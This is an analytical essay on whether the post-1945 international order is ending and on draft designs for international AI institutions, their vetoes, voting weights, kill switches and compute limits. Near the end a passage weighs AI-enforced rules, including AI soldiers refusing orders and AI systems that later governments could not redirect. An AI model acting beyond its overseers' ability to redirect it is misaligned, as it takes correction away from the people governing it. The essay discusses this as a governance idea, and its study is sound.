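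The League of Nations is a poor test of whether rules can outlast a leader's advantage, because the leading power, the United States, never joined. The UN is evidence against a simple realism, since Britain and France have kept their vetoes long after losing the power that earned them. But it is not a good example of Ikenberry's bargain, because the veto exempts the strongest states from the Security Council's authority and one of the founders, the Soviet Union, was a communist dictatorship. Ikenberry rests his case for 1945 mainly on the Western institutions.

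The IMF's history partly supports each theory. In 1944 the United States accepted a real limit on itself, the promise to sell gold at a fixed price, and in 1971 it dropped that promise because it had become too costly. Nobody could stop it, as realists would expect. As Ikenberry's fourth step predicts, the American veto, which protects the United States, has survived even though the country's share of world output has fallen by roughly half. But the United States is still the largest economy at market exchange rates and the strongest military power, so the IMF's history does not yet show what happens to rules that protect a founder after it loses its lead.

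Three settlements are too few to decide between the theories. Across Ikenberry's cases, the leader's advantage and the number of democracies rise together, so we can't tell which of them made the 1945 bargain fuller. The arrival of the atomic bomb that year and of a common enemy soon afterwards complicates the comparison further. Other settlements don't supply comparable cases, because those of 1648 and 1713 created no standing organisation and the Cold War ended without a great war or a new founding conference. Scholars can get more cases by comparing individual rules, such as the IMF's gold promise and its veto, but rules that the same governments wrote at the same conference are not independent tests.

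## Is the post-1945 order ending?

Ikenberry's theory implies that the rules of 1945 should outlast the power of the state that did most to write them. Many politicians and scholars now think the rules are failing sooner than that, while the United States is still the strongest state. The debate is muddled because people use "the order" for at least three things:

- *The Charter system* is the UN, with its ban on using force and the Security Council's power to bind members. Nearly every state belongs to it.
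- *American leadership* means NATO and the other US alliances, and the money and attention that American governments have given to international bodies.
- *The post-1989 liberal order* is what governments added after the Cold War, including the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1995, the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2002, and a general expectation that states would become more open and democratic.

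The usual phrase, "liberal international order", covers American leadership and the post-1989 additions, and some writers stretch it to include the UN. Any of the three could end while the others survived. Britain, for example, could lose its American alliance and keep its veto in the UN Security Council.

### Built to last or bound to fail?

Ikenberry thinks the order is resilient because rising states find it easy to join and hard to overturn. China grew rich by trading under its rules, and he expects governments that want more influence to seek it inside the existing institutions, since no rival has offered better ones. In a 2018 article he described the trouble as a crisis of authority. He argued that the order had taken in so many states after 1989 that the old bargains between the United States and its allies no longer suited it, but that governments still needed to cooperate. The World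 Health Organization offers some support for his view, because its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 while the United States was withdrawing.

The difficulty for Ikenberry's argument is that the main challenge to the order has come from the United States, which built it. The bargain he describes appeals only to a government that cares about later decades, and he was already writing in 2017 that the United States had begun to sabotage the order.

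Mearsheimer, in a 2019 article called "Bound to Fail", argues that the liberal order carried the causes of its own collapse:

1. Great powers that fear one another put security before ideology, so only a single dominant state can afford to build a liberal order. The United States had that position after 1989.
2. It used the position to spread democracy, to give international institutions more authority and to open markets.
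3. Spreading democracy met nationalist resistance and led to failed wars, while stronger institutions and open borders provoked voters at home.
4. Open markets cost jobs in rich countries and helped China to rise, which ended American dominance and with it the condition for the order.

On this account, the liberal order lasted only from about 1990 to 2019, and the Western order of the Cold War was an ordinary alliance against a rival. His article therefore does not predict the end of the UN. He expected some thin global arrangements to survive, alongside a bloc led by the United States and another led by China.

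It is hard to show that the order was bound to fail. The invasion of Iraq was a choice, and a more cautious version of the same order might have lasted longer. American policy in 2026 also fits his two blocs poorly, since Washington has put tariffs on its allies while President Trump seeks closer relations with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. The claim that the post-1989 order could not outlive American dominance has held up better.

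Amitav Acharya, a scholar of international relations, thinks both men overrate what the United States built. In *The End of American World Order* (2014) he pointed out that the Soviet bloc, China, India and much of Africa were largely outside the American order. He compares the world to a multiplex cinema, where several films run at once and no single studio controls the programme. The UN's World Social Report 2026 gives him some support. According to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General calls for Security Council reform over veto paralysis*, the report's researchers count 34 states that exert significant influence on others, up from six in the 1970s, though the number depends on how one defines "significant".

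Acharya's account describes development finance well, because a government can now choose between the World Bank and the Asian banks. It is less useful for understanding war, because only the Security Council can bind every state, and having a choice of institutions does not protect a weak country from a strong neighbour.

Other critics say the order was never liberal for most people. About 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in colonies and other dependent territories when the UN began. The United States helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. Patrick Porter argues in *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020) that American dominance always depended on coercion and exemptions for the United States. If so, Western governments are only now getting the treatment that others have long received.

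Weak states have found the postwar rules useful, even though the great powers that sponsored them have been hypocritical. Former colonies won a General Assembly declaration against colonialism in 1960. Days before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Kenya's ambassador told the Security Council that African states had accepted borders drawn by colonial powers because redrawing them would have meant endless war. States like Kenya stand to lose the most if the ban on conquest ends.

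Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agrees in part with these critics. At Davos on 20 January 2026 he said that countries like his had known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, since the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them. They went along with it because American power kept sea lanes open and finance stable. He called the change "a rupture, not a transition", because great powers had begun to use trade and finance as weapons, and he urged middle-sized states to act together.

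One reason to doubt Carney is that he was speaking a year into a single presidency. Trump's party lost control of Congress, which funds UN dues, in November 2026. But an ally the United States has threatened once will probably hedge against a repeat, even under a friendlier president, so part of the damage may last. Carney also listed the UN Charter's limits on force among Canada's commitments, so he was not announcing the Charter's end.

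### Which rules still hold?

As of early December 2026, the rules and commitments of each order stood roughly as follows.

| | Broken | Unused or stuck | Still followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter system | The ban on using force; the duty to pay dues on time | Monitoring of the sanctions on Iran | Membership, permanent seats, the veto, most peacekeeping mandates |
| American leadership | Support for allies' territory and trade | Membership of dozens of international bodies | The alliance treaties |
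| Post-1989 liberal order | Equal treatment in tariffs | Appeals at the WTO | WTO terms for most trade; ICC warrants where a government chooses to enforce them |

### Trade and courts since 1989

WTO members must treat one another's goods equally unless they have a separate trade agreement. In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs that varied by country, which this rule forbids. Any government that loses a case, including one over these tariffs, can block a final ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, after American governments blocked new appointments. Even so, the WTO estimated in 2025 that about 72 per cent of world goods trade still followed equal-treatment terms, down from about 80 per cent.

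The ICC tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. China, Russia and the United States have never been members, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of its judges and prosecutors. In a joint declaration at their summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the three countries' leaders noted the immunity of state officials and warned against abuses of power by the ICC, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Trump joins Putin, Xi in signing 'declaration of peace'*. One of them, Putin, has been under an ICC arrest warrant since 2023. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, called this pushback against the court the most interesting part of the summit in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

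The court still works when a government cooperates, as the Philippines did when it handed over its former president, Rodrigo Duterte, in March 2025. In practice it can try leaders who have lost power at home and have no great power protecting them, which is close to what its African critics have said for years.

### American leadership and the alliances

The United States has moved away from its old role faster than at any time since 1945. In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of American membership in all international organisations. On 24 February the United States voted with Russia against a UN General Assembly resolution on Ukraine sponsored by its European allies. In January 2026 it said it would leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. Its withdrawal from the WHO took effect that month, and it is due to leave UNESCO for the third time at the end of December.

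Founding privileges may explain why the list omits the UN and the World Bank. But the United States has also stayed in the Universal Postal Union, where it has no such privilege, so usefulness must be a factor too.

The alliances are harder to judge. In January 2026 Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs to make Denmark, a NATO ally, give up Greenland, then dropped the threat within days. A December 2023 law bars a president from leaving NATO without the Senate's approval or an act of Congress, and NATO was not on the withdrawal list. In June 2025 the allies promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of output by 2035, which a government might do either to keep the Americans in Europe or to prepare for their leaving. NATO's treaty lets each member decide what help to send, so the alliance's value depends on whether others expect the United States to help,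 and they could stop expecting that even if no member left.

The Shenzhen summit worried the allies for the same reason. It was the first three-way meeting of the American, Chinese and Russian leaders, and Britain and France had no part in it. The leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", as all five permanent members had jointly stated in January 2022. They promised larger supplies of fuel and a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for the dialogue. They did not mention Ukraine or Iran. China's foreign minister spoke of a "new paradigm", but Putin said afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it.

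There is little evidence so far that this is a new concert of three powers like the one that met at Yalta. The leaders at Yalta settled the veto and the fate of occupied countries, while those at Shenzhen settled almost nothing and, on UN reform, promised only to make the organisation more effective. The Korea Times reports that the three powers' officials will keep coordinating. Agreement among the three on who should sit on the Security Council would be much stronger evidence of a concert.

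### The ban on using force

Article 2 of the Charter forbids members from using force against one another, except in self-defence or with the Council's authority. Russia's war in Ukraine, which began in February 2022, is the longest current breach. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked Venezuela and seized its president, Nicolás Maduro, and on 28 February the United States and Israel began their second round of attacks on Iran. Mint reports that UN members widely see all three as violations of the Charter.

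Great powers have always broken this rule. In Engelsberg Ideas, Lowe lists British, French, Soviet, American and Russian wars fought without the Council's approval from 1956 onwards. Great powers have also fought two such wars at once before, in Egypt and Hungary in 1956. But the United States could force Britain and France out of Egypt then, and nobody has comparable leverage over Washington now.

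In a 1986 case that Nicaragua brought against the United States, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state confirms a rule if it breaks it but defends itself by claiming an exception. This is a better test of the ban on force than counting breaches, and by this test the ban is damaged but has survived. Russia claimed self-defence in 2022, and in January 2026 the American ambassador told the Security Council that the Venezuelan raid was a law enforcement operation. Trump, however, told the New York Times the same week that he did not need international law. If more leaders stop offering legal justifications, the ban will be much weaker than the number of wars suggests.

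Formal acceptance of conquest would be a more serious sign that the order is ending than another invasion. An American peace plan of November 2025 would have recognised Crimea, Luhansk and Donetsk as Russian in practice, but Ukraine did not accept those terms.

### The Security Council's output

| Indicator | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Council resolutions in a year | 57 (2021) | 44 (2025) |
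| Share of resolutions that all 15 members supported | 65.2% (2024) | 61.4% (2025) |
| UN regular budget | $3.72 billion (2025) | $3.45 billion (2026) |
| Unpaid regular-budget dues, autumn | $1.87 billion (2025) | $1.46 billion (2026) |
| Unpaid peacekeeping dues, autumn | $3.7 billion (2025) | $4.1 billion (2026) |
| States that had paid regular dues in full by 30 September | 136 (2025) | 141 (2026) |

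The number of Security Council resolutions has fallen every year since 2021, and 2025 had the fewest since 1991, according to Security Council Report's *January 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The Council has ended some missions and sanctions that it used to renew by resolution, which probably explains part of the decline. The 2025 total is still far above the Cold War average of about fifteen a year (646 resolutions from 1946 to 1989).

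The United Nations reports that Security Council vetoes fell in 2025 to their lowest level since 2021. The Council also adopted fewer decisions that year, and fewer drafts failed, so members seem to have put fewer contested texts to a vote. Myanmar's delegate told the General Assembly that "de facto vetoes" had paralysed the Council's work on his country without anyone casting a vote (United Nations). Vetoes blocked at least three drafts in 2026, on the Strait of Hormuz, Iran and Western Sahara, so the dip may have been brief.

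The Council can still agree to act in places where no permanent member has much at stake. In September 2025 it authorised a new force against gangs in Haiti by twelve votes to none.

The dispute over Iran is more worrying, because the permanent members no longer agree on which of the Council's decisions are in force. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended UN sanctions but included a "snapback" procedure. If a party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and by their account the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China say that the move was invalid and that the sanctions ended permanently that October.

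On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a panel of experts to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Britain's ambassador said that the sanctions remained binding on every state. But The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the committee that should oversee them has no chair and cannot work. Russia and China had already rejected eight candidates for the panel. Each government can therefore enforce the sanctions or ignore them, depending on whose legal argument it prefers. France may follow the example of the mostly Western-aligned states that set up their own team to monitor sanctions on North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024 (NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026)).

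### Who pays

The 2026 budget cut almost 19 per cent of the UN Secretariat's posts, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that peacekeeping lost 10 per cent of its budget in July. Late payment is the larger problem. In May a senior official warned that cash for the regular budget would run out in mid-August (United Nations). The UN got past that date, and in September the United States paid $725 million and China $641 million towards the regular budget, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council to pay on time.

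The United States still owes the UN more than $4 billion, most of it for peacekeeping. At current budgets its dues are a little over $2 billion a year, so it may be close to the two years of arrears at which it would lose its General Assembly vote, though not all of what it owes counts as arrears yet. The Assembly avoided applying that rule to great powers in 1964. Losing the vote would not affect the American veto in the Security Council.

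A State Department spokesman said in September that Washington was pressing the UN to cut more than $1 billion and 4,000 posts because it wanted the organisation to be "doing less, and to be doing it better", according to Prokerala's *US seeks $1 billion UN budget cut, 4,000 posts* (2026). Seeking these cuts is compatible with staying in the UN, and makes little sense as preparation for leaving it.

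The UN can still change its ordinary rules. For 75 years it had to credit unspent money to its members at the end of each budget period, even when it was unspent because some members had never paid. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly suspended this requirement for a four-year trial. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from the regular budget in January 2027, its controller said in Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). No permanent member could veto the decision, because it did not require a Charter amendment.

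### The founders' seats and the next Secretary-General

On 4 December 2026, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council still held their seats and vetoes. That week they were using the veto in a dispute over who should be the next Secretary-General. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December, and under Article 97 of the UN Charter the General Assembly appoints his successor on the Security Council's recommendation, which any of the five can veto.

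Candidates must now publish a vision statement and take part in webcast discussions, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*, but the Council's straw polls are secret. In the tenth, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with eleven members encouraging her and four against, including two permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had fewer supporters but only one permanent member against her. The American ambassador said the Council might need "contingency plans".

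The Security Council has chosen a Secretary-General late before, recommending Kurt Waldheim only on 21 December 1971, so a late choice is not in itself a sign of collapse. The Council also failed to choose in 1950, when the Soviet Union refused to give Trygve Lie a second term and the Assembly voted on its own to extend his time in office by three years. Guterres is leaving after two full terms, so diplomats are talking about a caretaker from among his deputies, though the Charter does not provide for one.

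## Which features of 1945 do proposals for AI institutions copy, and who would hold the privileges?

Governments have not founded an international body with binding powers over AI. The European Union's AI Act binds companies that do business there. A Council of Europe treaty, opened for signature in September 2024 and signed by some states outside Europe, requires those that ratify it to respect human rights in their use of AI. The main international initiatives since then have been voluntary or advisory. Two detailed drafts by researchers go much further, and each would give one or two states a larger privilege than any in the UN Charter.

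### What exists in late 2026

| Initiative | Who takes part | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, created in August 2025 | Independent experts on the panel; governments in the Dialogue | Reports on the evidence and a forum to discuss AI policy |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and of the European Commission at its launch | A request that UN members explore a new institution |
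| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September 2026 | The two governments | Talks and a channel for AI incidents |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | Six American technology companies | Voluntary safety measures |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six governments and ten AI companies | Pledges on testing, early warnings and shutting down faulty systems |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November 2026 | A summit hosted by the UN and Barbados | A request for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries |

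None of these gives any state a vote, a veto or authority over another state.

Finland and Norway, which launched the September call, came closest to proposing a new institution. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help to verify compliance, and convene states when AI passes certain levels of capability. None of the P5 signed at the launch, and neither did Italy or Poland, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*. (The headline's 22 states are really 22 leaders from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission.)

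DCNews also reports that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN. He left open whether it would be linked to the UN so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone. A rule for AI like the one that reserves IAEA board seats for the most advanced members would favour the United States and China, which had not signed.

The United States and China opened their own channel for AI talks after Presidents Trump and Xi met in September. Axios reported that Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House accord with companies has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. CNA also describes an October letter in which about 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were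 not enough. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents.

The Paris Call has the support of one permanent member of the Security Council, France. The American and Chinese governments have not signed it, nor have Google and Meta, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

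At Bridgetown, Guterres asked UN members to agree "within the next year" on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He also said that today's global institutions reflect the world of 1945 and need reform (HeadTopics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). Governments could agree on principles without deciding who gets a vote, but someone has to appoint independent overseers, and the argument over who does so will fall to Guterres's successor.

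### MacAskill's AGI project: who can pass and who can block

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), William MacAskill sets out a plan for several governments to build AGI together. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite organisation whose interim rules gave the United States a temporary majority. Members would pay for one very large project, hire one or more companies to do the work, and agree not to train the most advanced AI models outside it. He describes the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong.

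The project has nine founders. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Each member's voting power is based on its equity, the share of the project it owns. Companies can buy equity but cannot vote.

| Holder | Equity (%) | Votes if companies buy all the equity on sale (%) |
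|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 67.5 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | 19.5 |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10 | 13.0 |
| Later investors, both governments and companies | 23 | 0 |

Countries in good standing are those outside the project that agree not to train frontier models or attack its members. The last column assumes that their 10 per cent carries votes, which MacAskill does not specify.

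Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes, include what values to give the AI, when to release a model, which company to hire, which countries are in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty.

If governments buy all 23 points on sale, the United States will have 52 per cent of the votes and need another 14.7 points to pass a major decision. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine together could pass one with a third of a point to spare. The United States could block any decision. The rest of the world, with 48 per cent, could not pass one without it, but holders of more than a third of all votes could together block a major decision.

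If companies buy all 23 points instead, only 77 points carry votes, and the United States' 52 points are 67.5 per cent of them, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement alone. It would lose that power if governments bought more than one of the 23 points, because 52 is exactly two-thirds of 78. If unsold shares carried no votes, the United States could also meet the requirement alone on the first day, before anyone had bought the extra equity.

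MacAskill's main text prevents the United States from making major decisions alone by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade at least five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this requirement, so under that text the United States might be able to amend the treaty by itself, which no permanent member can do to the UN Charter. Anyone who uses the draft should restore the requirement.

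The junior founders would also have protections that do not depend on votes. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt its AI models and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill does not say whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, that power would resemble a Security Council veto more closely than anything in the voting rules.

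The treaty is interim, and members must replace it within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A committee of experts would decide whether AGI had been developed, if that were in doubt. Unless choosing the experts counted as a major decision, the United States could pick them and so influence when the five years began.

The draft doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the old rules continued, as Intelsat's did, the United States would gain from delay and could block any replacement that needed a two-thirds vote.

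### MIRI's agreement: two governments decide for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Its researchers think building superintelligence with anything like today's methods could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that might last for decades.

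The limits depend on how many calculations go into training an AI model. No one may use more than 10²⁴, slightly fewer than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, and either can refuse. This applies in every member country, so a French or Indian laboratory would need permission from both the United States and China.

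An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections. The two governments would also appoint that body's director and fund its budget. Scher and colleagues say that the Council emulates the "NPT's Board of Governors", by which they mean the IAEA's board. The resemblance is slight, because that board has 35 members and none of them has a veto. Other states could join the Council only if both members agreed.

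An amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Other parties can suggest changes, which the Council doesn't have to adopt, and all parties can attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues comment that revisions need "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires only the Council's agreement. The UN Charter constrains its privileged states much more, since the P5 cannot amend it without 124 other members. MIRI's researchers wanted few governments involved so that the rules could change as quickly as the technology does.

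The agreement drafted by MIRI's researchers has no end date. A member may leave on a year's notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is nearly the wording of the NPT. But it must first hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making machines. The NPT let North Korea leave with its nuclear plants intact, and the researchers want to prevent a repeat. The draft also lets the other parties attack a former member if there is credible evidence that it is building superintelligence.

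The Council decides whether a country has broken the agreement. Because it needs consensus, its two founders, the United States and China, could each block a finding against themselves, much as the P5 can veto sanctions against themselves. The protection is formally weaker than the P5's, since any member may take "Protective Actions" without asking the Council first. These can include sabotage and military strikes on data centres. In practice, very few states could attack an American or Chinese data centre and survive the retaliation. The Council would review such attacks afterwards, again by consensus, so either founder could block a condemnation of its own attacks.

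### A convention and a company

In a note for Forethought, MacAskill proposes a convention that would write the rules only once an intelligence explosion was beginning. The United States would commit in advance to pausing its most advanced AI development for a month when a panel of experts declared that this was happening. During the pause, delegates would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and the rights of digital beings. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, but the United States would probably still be "calling the shots".

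His comparison with the founding of the UN overstates the American role. He describes the United States as writing almost all of the Charter, but the other great powers bargained over its drafts and the smaller states won Article 10.

A month is also short for so many subjects, since the delegates at San Francisco needed two months for one treaty that was already in draft. MacAskill answers that governments would do much of the drafting beforehand, as the founders of new countries often do with constitutions. This matches 1945, since Pasvolsky had begun his work six years earlier. Whoever prepares the drafts will therefore have a large advantage before the convention opens.

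MacAskill raises the objection that the treaties would have no force if the United States became overwhelmingly powerful soon afterwards. He replies that the country might keep its promises anyway, or that the convention could require any further development to go through an international project. The second answer is much stronger, but it makes the project's voting rules the main issue.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would rely on companies instead of a new treaty organisation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that one or more companies build AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Stronger corporate governance and government safety rules would limit what the companies could do, and safeguards would reduce the risk of a government seizing foreigners' shares. He calls the model very imperfect, but thinks it more inclusive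 and practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon. Countries could buy influence without anyone voting to admit them, though a poor country could not buy much. Each company would remain under the legal power of the government where it is based.

### How closely the plans match the post-1945 rules

| Proposal | Compared with the Security Council veto | Compared with IMF quotas | Compared with the NPT's 1967 cutoff |
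|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's AGI project | The United States can block everything, and any four founders can block major decisions. | Votes follow equity, but the treaty sets the American share at 52 per cent. | The treaty names nine founders, and later members have a lesser status. |
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China can each block the Council. | There are no weighted votes. | People can go on using models trained before the agreement, even those above the limit. |
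| MacAskill's convention | The plan has no formal veto, but the United States would lead the drafting. | There are no weighted votes. | Only countries that pause when the United States does can send delegates. |
| Bostrom's shareholding model | The plan gives no state a veto, but the home government can still regulate the company. | Votes follow shares, which investors can trade. | There is no cutoff, though early investors may buy more cheaply. |

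MIRI's limits favour whoever trained large models first, although they look the same for everyone. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. They would let people keep using these models because developers have already released many of them and nobody could take them back. But the companies that own unreleased models, mostly American and Chinese, would keep something that no newcomer could lawfully train. This resembles the NPT's 1967 cutoff. The advantage would be greater the later the agreement began, because the existing models would be more capable.

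MacAskill's project is closer to Intelsat than to the IMF. The United States has 16.5 per cent of IMF votes, enough to block major decisions but not to pass anything alone. In MacAskill's project, it could pass every ordinary decision on its own. The IMF must also review members' shares every five years, while the treaty for MacAskill's project schedules only one renegotiation.

### Attracting the strongest or binding them

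At San Francisco, the great powers joined an organisation that could not use force or sanctions against them. Any plan for an AI institution has a similar problem, because the states furthest ahead in AI have the least need to join and their conduct matters most.

MacAskill relies mainly on incentives to bring in the United States. It would share the costs, draw on other countries' researchers, be first in line for chips, and largely control a monopoly. Its partners could also pressure it by refusing to sell it chip-making equipment or threatening to sell to China. He admits that such threats look unlikely today, but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed that another country was about to build AGI. He adds that they might not need to be very credible, because the United States would be giving up so little.

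That last argument also shows a weakness of the plan, because the less the United States gives up, the less the project restrains it. The founders' two-thirds, the divided models and the kill switches are the rules that would really bind it, and American negotiators would probably try hardest to remove them. The other countries would need to insist on these rules before the United States had the technology it wanted. The Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans have a hold over chips like the one other governments had over Intelsat's ground stations, but it may last only until the United States can make its own chips or has enough of them.

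MIRI's agreement would bind the strongest states more tightly. The United States and China would both have to stop training larger models, although each could veto changes and inspect the other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that neither government is currently willing to sign. China would have to accept a freeze that began while the United States was ahead, as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

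MIRI's terms are more even-handed than those of the Baruch Plan, which would have surveyed Soviet uranium long before the United States gave up its bombs. Under the MIRI agreement, both sides would have to register their large chip clusters within 120 days. Each government could then use the register to find and strike the other's data centres. MIRI's researchers count this as a benefit because the threat of an attack would deter cheating. Stalin's government saw a similar risk as a reason to refuse the Baruch Plan, since thorough inspection would have shown American bombers where the Soviet plants were.

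### What the excluded states could object to

Of the UN Security Council's five permanent members, only the United States and Britain would be founders of MacAskill's project, and only the United States and China would sit on the first Council in MIRI's plan. France and Russia have a veto in the Security Council but would have no special position in either plan, so both have a reason to prefer the existing institutions.

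China would have little power in MacAskill's project. He leaves it off the list of founders because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it, and invites it to buy equity later. Even if China bought all 23 percentage points on sale, it would need a little over ten more to block a major decision. To join, it would have to give up its own frontier training. If it declined, the project's members would cut it off from AI-related trade. A government with its own advanced AI industry has little reason to accept either outcome.

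No founder of the project is in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. MacAskill admits that the list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust" to most of the world's people, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. He says a UN-led project would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but rejects it as less feasible, more generous to authoritarian governments, and vulnerable to deadlock in the Security Council.

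The 10 per cent he reserves for countries in good standing would bring them money but not much influence. He divides half of it equally and half by population, so India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would get a share of less than 1 per cent. A seat on the governing board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment, so India would have to buy an additional stake to get one. New Zealand, one of the eight junior founders, would also fall well below 1 per cent if they divided their 15 points in proportion to the size of their economies.

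Governments at Bridgetown made demands that conflict with both drafts. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for countries that lack them. Under MIRI's rules, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. A regional pool could run existing models but could not do serious training without American and Chinese approval. MacAskill's project would allow more training, because it restricts only runs above 10²⁷ calculations, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

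Guterres put the objection more generally, saying that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Neither draft does much to answer this objection. Defenders could reply that a voice is of little use in a body that the leading AI powers ignore, which was the great powers' argument to small states in 1945. The small states accepted that argument because the alternative was no organisation at all. The alternative today is also no binding institution, but governments that already have the UN may be less willing to accept a new institution on these terms.

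Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it would not be a founder under either plan. MacAskill leaves it out to make Chinese participation more likely, although he includes four other countries because they are essential to the chip supply. He would let Taiwan join later as "Chinese Taipei". MIRI's researchers suggest that Taiwan promise to follow their agreement without being a party, as it does with the NPT.

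## Where does the comparison between 1945 and an AI transition fail?

MacAskill's AGI project and MIRI's agreement borrow rules that governments wrote after 1945, but an AI transition would differ from 1945 in at least five ways. AI systems might enforce the rules themselves. Power might shift within years of an institution's founding instead of decades, and companies might hold much of that power. No war has removed the old institutions to make room for new ones, and governments may have very little time to plan. Some of these differences would help an institution outlast the UN, and others would shorten its life or stop governments from founding it.

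### Rules that AI systems enforce

States have weakened the postwar rules by evading them, reinterpreting them, and changing their aims when new governments took office. AI might prevent all three.

| How postwar rules lost force | Example | What AI enforcement might change |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The United States and Britain invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval. | AI soldiers and officials would refuse orders that broke the rule. |
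| Reinterpretation | The General Assembly found a role for itself in the word "primary". | An AI that knew the founders' intentions would rule on what the word meant. |
| Later governments | Nixon's administration dropped the gold promise that Roosevelt's had made. | A new government would inherit AI systems that it could not redirect. |

The fullest case for this is the paper by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman for Forethought. They consider an AGI-enforced institution, whose rules AI systems interpret and carry out. The argument has four steps:

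1. *Store the goal.* A written text records too little, and nobody can ask the Bible's authors about a new technology. An AGI could discuss many hard cases with the founders and keep what it learned as data. Copies protect data from errors. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of an error at some point, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001 per cent.
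2. *Give the work to systems that share the goal.* Human officials also care about their careers, families and beliefs. Designers could build AI systems without such distractions and test them in many simulated crises.
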